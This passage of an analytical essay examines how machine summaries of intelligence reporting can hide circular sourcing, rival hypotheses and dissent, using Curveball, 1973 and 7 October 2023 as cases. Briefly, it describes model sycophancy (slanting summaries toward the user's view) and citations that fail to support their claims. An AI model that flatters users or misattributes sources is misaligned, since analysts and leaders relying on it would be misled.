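- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them.
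- In April 2002 another foreign service, while inclined to believe much of his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002 a BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative added that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially.

The division chief passed on the lunchtime warning but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The people who most doubted Curveball therefore didn't know how much depended on him. Many readers of the estimate didn't know that either, or that anyone doubted him.

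In December 2002 the doubters met one of the CIA's weapons analysts to settle the matter. A senior officer from the division argued that nobody had properly checked the source, Curveball. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. A press account reproduced in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* describes a similar exchange, in which an analyst had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the Internet and a CIA operations officer retorted that Curveball had found them there too.

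An aide to the agency's deputy director then summarised the December meeting in a memorandum. The aide opened with the favourable judgment, reached "after an exhaustive review", and only later mentioned that the BND might be downgrading its view of Curveball. The commission found that criticism of Curveball seemed to grow milder whenever someone put it in writing or passed it up the hierarchy.

On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had been unable to verify the reporting of Curveball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nine days later Secretary of State Colin Powell presented that claim to the United Nations Security Council. The CIA's European division chief said he had raised the problem with both the director and the deputy director in the days before the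 speech, but neither remembered this. The presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure found no evidence that anyone told Powell. The BND officer in charge of the case was aghast when he heard the speech, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Powell also used information from the source linked to the exile group, months after the Defense Intelligence Agency issued its fabrication notice. The agency had neither recalled the original report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the connection themselves. An agency official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to prepare Powell's speech but did not realise that the passage under discussion came from that source.

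The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the wall. Investigators had already learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he claimed to have seen. The CIA recalled his reports that May. In 2011 he admitted that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

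A proper source trail might not have stopped the error. The analysts who trusted Curveball most had seen many of the warnings and explained them away. But Powell and his staff spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, and a source trail would have given them good reason to question a claim that rested on one man no American had been allowed to interview.

### How one source becomes several

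In the missile example, treating one agent's account as three independent reports raised the estimated chance of a test from 43% to 87%, because each independent report multiplies the odds again. The phrase "several reports" in a summary could describe either three independent reports or three reports that repeat one agent's account.

The error gets far worse as reports accumulate. Suppose a source files 100 reports, each of which multiplies the odds by only 1.1. An analyst who treats them as independent would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000, turning odds of 1 to 4 into near certainty. Analysts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but a thick file on one subject can have the same effect on a reader.

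Doubt about a source limits how strongly its reports can support a claim. Let *f* be the probability that the source is inventing everything. Assume that a fabricating source would tell the same story whether or not it was true and, generously, that an honest source would always be right. The analyst is then certain to hear the story if it is true, and hears it with probability *f* if it is false. The reports, however many there are, can therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1/*f*.

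If the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the source is a fabricator, the odds can at most double, from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If the chance is one in ten, the odds can reach 10:4, or 71%. Nobody can precisely measure the chance that a real agent is a fabricator, but the calculation shows why a summary should use its limited space to describe the source before it gives the number of reports.

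One bad source can also affect judgments on other subjects. A CIA analyst told the Silberman-Robb commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on confidence about its biological weapons. Curveball's account helped convince some analysts that Iraq was also hiding a chemical programme, but an ordinary list of citations would not have named him as a source for that conclusion.

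### Do models' citations hold up?

Researchers have mostly tested citations on the open web, where the simplest test is whether the cited page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 53,090 web addresses from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work. Some of these pages had gone offline, but 3% to 13% of all the addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those may have been real.

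Dead links are largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept returning addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. An intelligence service has an easier task than a web search company because its archive holds a known set of report numbers, and software can reject any number outside that set.

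It is harder to tell whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write cited reports. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
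|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

With most of these models, a linked page on the right subject often doesn't support the specific claim, so a reader in a hurry might be wrongly reassured by a glance at it.

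The scoring was strict, so the last column may be too low. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not meant to attribute to that source. Another model did the scoring, although the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. All the models in the study are older than today's best, but newer models may not score higher, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower than the versions before them.

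The share of claims supported by their cited sources also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, that share dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. If so, citations should be much more reliable in a summary of six reports than in a summary of several hundred, which is where an intelligence service most wants help.

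A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. A summary of Curveball's false reports could have passed all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, because the reports existed, were about mobile laboratories, and supported everything the summary said.

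### What links, quotations and descriptors can fix

Linking each sentence to the passage behind it makes fabrications much quicker to find. Some AI companies already offer this, and Anthropic's version can identify the exact characters in the source document. However, links don't reveal a report that the summary left out, and they can make circular reporting look like independent confirmation. A sentence about a missile test that correctly links to three reports appears to have three sources, even if all three reports rely on the same one.

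Quoting a source keeps its original wording, including its hedges, and software can check the quotation against the source letter by letter. But a quotation can still begin or end in the wrong place. A summary could accurately quote the agent as saying that a test is "likely within two weeks" but leave out "if the fuel arrives on time". Quotation also preserves any mistake in the source, so an exact quotation of the Tonkin translation would still have wrongly reported the loss of two boats.

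Including source descriptors in the summary helps the reader more than either of these, because it puts the agent's access and motives next to the claim. The descriptors take up space, so a model under a tight word limit is likely to shorten them. A service could instead use software to copy them unchanged into a margin or a footnote. But a copied descriptor is no more reliable than the original, so every summary of Curveball's reports would have included the words "deemed credible".

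Descriptors also won't reveal a repeated source if two agencies describe the same person differently. Agencies could give each human source one permanent number across all code names, so that software could count people instead of reports. This would connect reports 1 and 2 but probably miss report 3, because the diplomat heard the story second-hand and may not have known where it came from. The numbers would need protection, since a spy who saw them could work out which reports came from the same person.

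The Silberman-Robb commission complained that the agencies had no electronic way to track which sources lay behind a finished paper or briefing, so they could not easily correct everything that relied on a bad report. Machine-readable links could make those corrections easier. If every summary kept its links, a fabrication notice could trigger a search for every text that used the source, and a warning to the readers of those texts. The search would miss any sentence that someone had pasted into an email or a slide without the link.

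### Readers without clearance

All these remedies help most when readers can open the source, and many can't. Agencies restrict reports by secrecy level and often by subject, and an agent's safety may depend on keeping the original from almost everyone. Operational messages about Curveball reached the CIA's weapons analysts but not analysts at other agencies, even though those agencies had to agree on the Iraq estimate.

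Intelligence products usually include less sourcing as their audience grows. ODNI requires agencies to remove sourcing before they publish a product, and to alter or remove it where necessary in less secret copies. Some products end with a tearline, a version at a lower classification that more people may read. The endnotes go above the tearline, so readers who receive only the lower part do not get them. In *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), ODNI tells agencies to write tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects their secrets. This lets more people read the tearline, but leaves more readers unable to check its claims against the sources.

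Directive 206 does let a less secret copy keep a standard identifier for the source document, because the identifier is unclassified. A reader who cannot open the source can at least give the identifier to a colleague who can. In 2015 ODNI also told agencies to develop links that would open cited material according to each reader's digital credentials.

A summarising tool has to respect the same limits. If it searches only what the reader may see, a reader without access to intercepts will get a summary of the missile case that omits the cancelled fuel delivery, with no sign that anything is missing. If it searches everything, its wording could give away a secret. Even a notice that "restricted reporting contradicts this" would reveal that such reporting exists.

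Someone with full access could write a short description of the sources that is safe for the wider audience. For example, they could write "one agent, whom our own officers have not met", which helps the reader judge how far to trust the claim while revealing little about the agent's identity. The reader could not check this description, so the service would need cleared staff to audit a sample of such descriptions against the original reports.

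## Does a summary help or hinder the testing of rival explanations?

A reader can trace every line of a summary to a sound source and still see only one explanation of the evidence. Directive 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, and the best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in a chapter of the same name in the 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*.

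Heuer thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. The trouble is that the same evidence may support other answers just as well. Heuer's method makes the analyst compare all the explanations at once, in eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the subject differently.
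2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each explanation. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if the explanation were true but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
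5. Work down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items, and what would change if one of them were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

The finished matrix gives a reviewer a record of what the analyst considered.

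### Evidence that fits every explanation

Heuer illustrates the third and fourth steps with a medical example. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because so many illnesses cause fever.

The value of an item of evidence for choosing between explanations A and B depends on the probability of seeing it if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. The analyst multiplies the odds of A against B by this ratio. If 90% of patients with either of two illnesses have a fever, the ratio is 1, so a fever does not change the odds, and neither would ten more symptoms that are equally common in both illnesses. A summary can therefore list many pieces of accurate evidence for a conclusion and still give the reader no reason to prefer that conclusion to a rival.

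### The missile case, from the reports and from the summary

The six fictional reports on a possible missile test show how this works in practice. Suppose an analyst considers three explanations:

- **Test:** the state will test a missile by 17 March, two weeks after the agent's report.
- **Maintenance:** the site is doing routine work, and the state has no plans for a test.
- **Deception:** the state has no plans for a test but has fed the agent a false story about one.

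An analyst with the original reports might fill in the matrix like this:

| Evidence | Test | Maintenance | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent expects a test if the fuel arrives (reports 1 to 3) | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No missile on the pad, but cloud covers half of it (report 4) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| An officer cancels a fuel delivery (report 5) | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
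| A partner service thinks the activity is probably routine (report 6) | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Some of these entries are debatable. The cancelled fuel counts against deception because a state that wanted outsiders to expect a test would have little reason to cancel it. Another analyst might disagree, but with the matrix both analysts can at least see where they differ.

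The satellite image fits all three explanations, so the analyst can remove it. On the remaining evidence, a test is the least likely explanation. The agent's account has only one row because all three reports come from one person. If the analyst gave each report its own row, maintenance would have three items against it and drop from joint first to last.

Now suppose the analyst has only the four-line summary. Its last line, that a test is "imminent", is a conclusion, so it doesn't belong in the matrix.

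| Evidence | Test | Maintenance | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple sources" report that a test will take place | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The launch pad is empty | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Maintenance is "consistent with launch preparations" | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

The test, previously in last place, now ties with deception for first, and maintenance has dropped from joint first to last. An analyst who assumes that several sources would be hard to fool at once would then choose the test over deception, having followed the method correctly both times.

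The effect on the probabilities is just as large. Starting from a 20% chance of a test, the agent's report raised the estimate to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. If an intercept like report 5 is four times as likely when no test is coming, it would cut the odds to 3 to 16, or 16%. A reader who takes "multiple sources" to mean three independent ones, and never learns about the fuel, would arrive at 87%.

The original reports also suggest an explanation missing from the list: the state may have planned a test and postponed it. The agent expected a test only if the fuel arrived on time, and five days later an officer cancelled a delivery. This explanation fits every row of the first matrix, and an analyst could add it at the fourth step. An analyst who reads only the summary is unlikely to think of it, because the summary omits both the condition and the cancellation.

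Adding another explanation, deception, reveals a weakness in the method. Suppose the state is preparing a test and hiding it, with the missile indoors and a staged phone call about the fuel. That also fits every row, because a clever enough deceiver could account for any report, so the count would rank an elaborate deception equal to a simple postponement. Heuer sensibly advises analysts to keep deception on the list at least until they have searched for it systematically, since competent deceivers leave little evidence. But an explanation shouldn't win because no report could contradict it. Most US agencies made a similar mistake over Iraq's aluminium tubes when they dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. Heuer's safeguard is to require that the analyst, not the matrix, make the final decision.

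### Does the method work for people?

It would be unfair to criticise summaries for disrupting a method of testing rival explanations that doesn't help. Intelligence services adopted the method widely before anyone had properly evaluated it, and the results since then have been disappointing.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half learned the method in a half-day session before the experiment, and the others learned it afterwards. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 of the man's characteristics, such as his languages, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By the rules of probability, the best answer was the Conda tribe, at 46%. The Dengo,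 though the largest tribe, came second at 31%.

| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on certain assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
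| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

(The smaller totals cover only the analysts whose written work allowed the researchers to judge.)

Guessing at random would have produced about six correct answers in each group, so neither group did well. The training improved some habits that Heuer cared about, but it also seems to have drawn analysts' attention away from the size of the tribes, which the method doesn't cover. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule of relying solely on inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tests the method as analysts use it after brief training.

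*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) is a second paper on the same trial of 50 analysts, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It examines the probabilities the analysts gave. The trained analysts were better at rating how useful each fact was, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

Mandel and colleagues think the rule is partly to blame. Suppose four items of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of –2. A second explanation has one item weakly in its favour and one weakly against, for a score of –1. The method ranks the second explanation higher because it doesn't count the four items that support the first. Few explanations in intelligence can be disproved by a single piece of contrary evidence.

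A statistical correction helped far more than the training. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged the analysts' answers. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%.

Other studies give the method little more support. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* cites a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which people interpreted evidence in an intelligence scenario. The method reduced neither confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. An earlier study of 24 people, described by Dhami and colleagues, found that the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among those with some. A 2016 review by RAND, an American research institute, found that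 US agencies did not systematically evaluate structured techniques of this kind. In its small pilot study, papers that used them covered a wider range of outcomes than other papers, though this doesn't show that they were more accurate.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, objects that Heuer's approach treats failure as psychological and overlooks errors of logic. The counting rule is one such error, because even an unbiased analyst who used it would sometimes get the wrong answer.

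Dhami and colleagues doubt that the method would do better on real problems, since it didn't help with a neat one. Their argument is persuasive about scoring evidence, but their task supplied all four explanations and all the relevant facts, so it could not show whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they had missed or notice that a report ought to exist. The method may still be valuable for these two steps, which a summary is most likely to undermine.

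### How a summary narrows the field

A summary influences which explanations an analyst considers before the analyst has begun to list them. An analyst who reads that "a missile test will take place within two weeks" is likely to ask when it will happen and how large the missile is, and has no particular reason to think of maintenance. If the summary instead described unexplained activity at a site, the analyst would be more likely to ask what the activity is for, and might think of maintenance within a minute.

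The best evidence on how strongly an AI system's framing can influence experts comes from data analysis. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause and effect analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the specialists did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations.

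Both options in this study were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error. The agent also argued openly for its choice, whereas a summary usually presents a choice without arguing for it. The result may therefore be lower for summaries, although readers could find it harder to resist a choice they don't notice.

The specialists' explanations are more worrying for intelligence work. When asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. McMahon wanted analysts who use AI to be able to explain their own reasoning and evidence. Although a coin flip had determined much of their analysis, many of these specialists could probably have met that requirement.

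**Missing evidence.** Heuer tells analysts to consider what they would expect to see if each explanation were true, and then to ask why they don't see it. Before a missile test, for example, a state may warn ships and aircraft to stay clear of the area. None of the six reports mentions a warning. That is evidence against a test if a collector has looked for one and found nothing, but it means very little if nobody has looked. Even a perfect summary of the six reports would not mention that a warning is missing, because none of the reports does.

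A summary service could also narrow the range of explanations an analyst considers through its choice of reports to summarise. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a Washington think tank's brief from around 2020, proposes software that learns an analyst's preferences and recommends similar reports. It also expresses hope that AI will bring up reports that contradict an analyst's view. These aims conflict unless designers deliberately reconcile them. Otherwise, an analyst who has spent a month opening reports about launches would get more of those and fewer about maintenance.

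### When the question contains the answer

Analysts can themselves exclude rival explanations by how they word a prompt. If an analyst asks for "the evidence that the state is preparing a test", a model that follows the request literally will collect that evidence and may leave out the rest. Every line of the result could be accurate, but the analyst might later remember it as a summary of the whole file.

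Models may also adjust their answers to suit the user's opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because it had made the model too agreeable. Developers have worked on the problem since, and it is unclear how often current models would slant a summary of conflicting intelligence reports toward the analyst's opinion.

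An agency could easily test this by giving a model the same six reports many times and varying only the sentence of the prompt in which the user says whether they believe the explanation is a test, maintenance or deception. If the entries in the matrix change with the user's belief, the analyst is partly getting their own opinion back. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for tradecraft standards to cover "prompt traceability", which would let a reviewer see whether the analyst had assumed the answer in the prompt.

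The risk is greater for leaders who question a model directly, a practice the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo discusses in Time's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026). Suppose a president asks a chatbot how to respond to next week's missile test. A good analyst would first point out that the test may not happen. A model that can access only public news might have no information that anyone doubts it will, and could produce a sensible list of responses to an event that nobody is planning. The president would also have bypassed the agencies whose job is to record a different view.

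In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI researcher Bryson (2026) answers a South Korean journalist's questions about leaders' use of AI. Bryson sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well, and argues that the more powerful the person, the more important it is to have a network of people who hold that power to account.

Direct access to a model has some merit, because human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, often for the sake of their careers. A president could ask a model for the strongest case against a favoured policy and get it in a minute, in private, without putting anyone's job at risk. But this only works for leaders who want to hear that case, and they probably already listen to critical advisers.

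### What models could add

Advocates think AI could make testing alternative explanations routine. The Cipher Brief's contributor says AI tools can now test rival hypotheses "at scale", but gives no data. CSIS also predicted that AI would suggest alternative explanations.

The human trials are a better argument for these tools than the ones their advocates make. Only one of the 25 trained analysts scored the evidence consistently. Across both groups, four of the five analysts who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. These numbers are small, but they support Dhami and colleagues' suggestion that software could take over some of the mental work. A program can apply the same rule to every cell, and that rule can improve on Heuer's count by including starting probabilities and evidence both for and against each hypothesis.

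A current model could solve the tribe problem exactly by writing a few lines of code. Real reports are harder because they don't come with probabilities. Someone has to estimate how likely an officer would be to cancel a fuel delivery if a test were coming. A model can suggest a figure and do the arithmetic correctly, but the conclusion will be no better than that estimate.

Models should also be useful for listing explanations. Heuer notes that people are not very good at thinking of all the possibilities, and recommends doing it with a group of colleagues. A model can suggest twenty explanations in seconds to an analyst working alone. Heuer also warns that more than seven may be unmanageable, so the analyst would have to combine or discard most of them. A long list can also look complete, and an analyst who sees it first may stop trying to think of others. It would be safer to write down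 a few explanations before asking the model for more.

Arguing against a draft is another promising use of a model. Some services assign this job to people, who may hold back to avoid annoying colleagues. A model's objections would be limited by what it reads. Given only the four-line missile summary, it could point out that "multiple sources" is vague, but it could not mention the cancelled fuel. It would need the original reports, and preferably a search for others that the first model never received.

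Averaging may help less with models than it did with the British analysts, because ten answers from the same model are likely to share many mistakes.

Direct tests on intelligence exercises go back to 2024, when Yousuf and colleagues tried to improve on the weak results of simply giving a model a set of fictional field reports. They built a system that condensed each report, linked it to related ones, and developed several lines of investigation as new reports came in. It separated relevant reports from irrelevant ones better than standard software did, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1 on the three exercises, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for the software. Condensing the reports first made almost no difference to these scores. The system also produced better narratives on the large exercises, but its reasoning remained superficial, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked the creativity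 to build a convincing argument.

Those models are long out of date, but one feature of the system's design is still worth avoiding. The system wrote its final account from the longest chain of connected events, which favours the story with the most reports behind it. In the missile case that would be the agent's story, which has three reports, all from one person. The single intercept about the fuel might be left out.

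A new test could give some models the original reports of a fictional case and others only a summary. Human analysts should take the same test, because some of the harm may come from condensing the reports, whoever reads the summary. The testers should score whether each model or analyst listed the correct explanation and how likely they thought it was. The testers could also ask for forecasts of real events that have not happened yet.

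## What happens to dissent when many reports become one text?

An analyst with a rival explanation still has to get it to someone who can act on it. It normally goes through supervisors and coordination with other analysts, most of whom may already agree on a different explanation, so governments have created separate channels for disagreement.

### Four dissent channels

In a joint US intelligence assessment, an agency or senior official who disagrees can record an alternative view beside the majority's, as the State Department's intelligence bureau did over Iraq in 2002. The assessment of foreign threats to the 2020 US election, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in March 2021, also includes a dissent. The agencies judged with high confidence that China had not tried to change the outcome, but the national intelligence officer for cyber issues thought, with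 moderate confidence, that China had taken at least some steps against President Trump's re-election. A summary stating that "US intelligence found no Chinese attempt to sway the election" would report the majority view accurately but omit the dissent.

Analysts can also complain to the analytic ombuds. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombuds, reported to senators on the same election work. He found that some China analysts were reluctant to see their work used because they disagreed with the administration's policies. Russia analysts complained that managers had held back their findings because readers didn't welcome them. So political pressure on analysis can come from analysts as well as their superiors.

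Since 1971, State Department employees have been able to object to a policy through the Dissent Channel. The department's policy planning staff must ensure that they get a reply, and the rules forbid retaliation. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for a research institute that serves the US government, Hanauer and Connell (2024) recommend a similar channel for intelligence analysts. They concede that it would not make leaders more receptive, but think it would at least ensure that other views reached leaders.

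Israel has gone further and given a small unit in its military intelligence directorate the job of arguing against whatever the directorate currently believes. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite is reasonable."

| Channel | What it carries | How a machine summary could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative view in a US assessment | A named agency's disagreement and its reasons | The summary gives only the majority's judgment |
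| Analytic ombuds | A complaint about bias or poor tradecraft | Analysts who never learn that a summary dropped their caveat have nothing to complain about |
| Dissent Channel | An employee's objection to a policy | Officials read a digest of several messages instead of the messages |
| Ipcha Mistabra | A written case against the prevailing view | Software treats the paper as one document among dozens |

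### Israel in 1973

On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli military intelligence had relied on a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the surprise, found that analysts had used this theory to explain away numerous warnings. When Egypt and Syria massed forces of unprecedented size at the front, the analysts interpreted this as a defensive deployment by Syria and an exercise by Egypt. On 5 October they still rated war as "low probability". The theory was also wrong about Egypt's aim. Hanauer and Connell explain that President Anwar Sadat didn't need to win, because he wanted a war damaging enough to force Israel to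 negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula.

Some people did read the signs correctly. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on.

The commission also criticised Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, for failing to use "additional measures" that might have revealed important information. Historians, including Uri Bar-Joseph, have since identified these as listening devices that Israel had secretly attached to Egyptian communication lines. Zeira kept them switched off for most of the crisis because he feared Egypt would find them. According to Bar-Joseph, the defence minister and the chief of staff thought the devices were on, so the lack of warnings from Israel's best source reassured them. A machine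 summary that mentions no intercepts can give readers the same false reassurance if the software never searched the intercepts.

Before the war, military intelligence was the only body in Israel that evaluated the reporting, so the prime minister and cabinet received a single view. The commission thought this had serious consequences, and recommended removing the chief of staff, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. The Foreign Ministry responded to the commission's criticism by setting up its own research department, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Hanauer and Connell also trace the review unit to the commission's recommendations.

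Zvi Zamir, who led the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in 1973, described the results as "pluralism on paper" in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau* (2016). The services exchanged written assessments but did not meet to debate what the underlying reports meant.

### Israel in 2023

On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 attackers led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, broke through the border and killed more than 1,160 people. According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, an account of the military's first inquiries, the Israeli army's Southern Command had assumed a worst case of about 70 attackers in two places. The prevailing assumption this time was that Hamas wanted calm to keep money and work permits flowing into Gaza, and that it couldn't mount a large invasion.

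Israel had a copy of the invasion plan, code-named Jericho Wall. Most officers who saw it dismissed it as an aspiration. In July 2022 a general ordered preparations based on it, but nobody carried them out. Zitun reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began. The head of the Operations Division had never been briefed on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Hanauer and Connell cite a claim that even the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that obtained the plan, did not know about it.

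Junior staff had noticed Hamas rehearsing:

- Three months before the attack an experienced analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a day-long Hamas exercise resembled the captured plan. A colonel brushed off the warning.
- A Unit 8200 report described training for raids in which Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to an article in Lawfare, a US national security site. On 7 October the attackers took 251.
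- Soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported people with maps examining the fence and digging beside it, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A superior told them that the people were farmers. A commander threatened one soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".
- Days before the attack a sergeant in Unit 8200 emailed senior officers that the invasion was "no longer a plan only on paper".

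Hanauer and Connell describe two briefings that omitted this dissent. On 3 October Unit 8200 briefed the head of military intelligence for 90 minutes without mentioning its own analysts' warnings about Gaza. At about the same time, briefers told senior leaders that Israel had deterred Hamas from a major attack. The briefers left out the captured plan, the exercises and the border soldiers' reports. The leaders heard a human summary of the prevailing view, and it gave them no reason to ask for more.

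Other sources were never properly considered because the services had neglected them. Israel had few reliable agents in Gaza and had cut back its interception there. Only three people in the army's Gaza Division were still following Hamas's ground forces. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that the border soldiers' reports had not gone into a database, although he has an interest in blaming the army.

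Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a retired general who leads an inquiry into the handling of the plan, was shocked that serious people in the intelligence units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture behind it. A transcript can record every word and still lose the tone that a skilled listener would have recognized as a sign that a drill was not just an exercise. Numa made these comments at a public event and gave no example of a warning that the software had missed.

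In February 2025 the military reported that nobody had systematically challenged the assumption about Hamas. It also said that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the sergeant's email, unless the investigators meant that nobody had predicted the exact date.

A committee under another retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed the military's investigations later in 2025 and reached a different conclusion. It found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence and acknowledged that the border soldiers had seen signs well beforehand, according to Israel National News. It also judged that nobody had properly investigated the handling of Jericho Wall, which is now Numa's task. Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that the military had to redo five of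 its inquiries. Explanations of the failure remain provisional because Israel still had no independent state commission by October 2026, as Helm (2026) notes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

### Why the review unit did not prevent the surprise

Nobody suppressed the review unit's warning. Its head argued in two papers, on 21 and 26 September 2023, that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He recalled that the papers went to all military and political decision-makers, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

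The unit had one civilian and a few reservists to challenge assessments of every threat Israel faced. It worked apart from the main body of analysts. Hanauer and Connell think this isolation improved its reasoning by freeing it from pressure to conform, but made its conclusions easier to ignore.

The isolation may also have separated the argument from the best evidence for it. In the passages The Times of Israel quotes, the unit's head argued that Hamas had reason to disrupt both the growing ties between Israel and Saudi Arabia and the recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority, but he did not mention the captured plan or the exercises. Unit 8200's analysts had evidence of what Hamas was practising, and the review unit had an explanation of why it might act then. Together these would have made a stronger warning, but no one appears to have put them in the same document.

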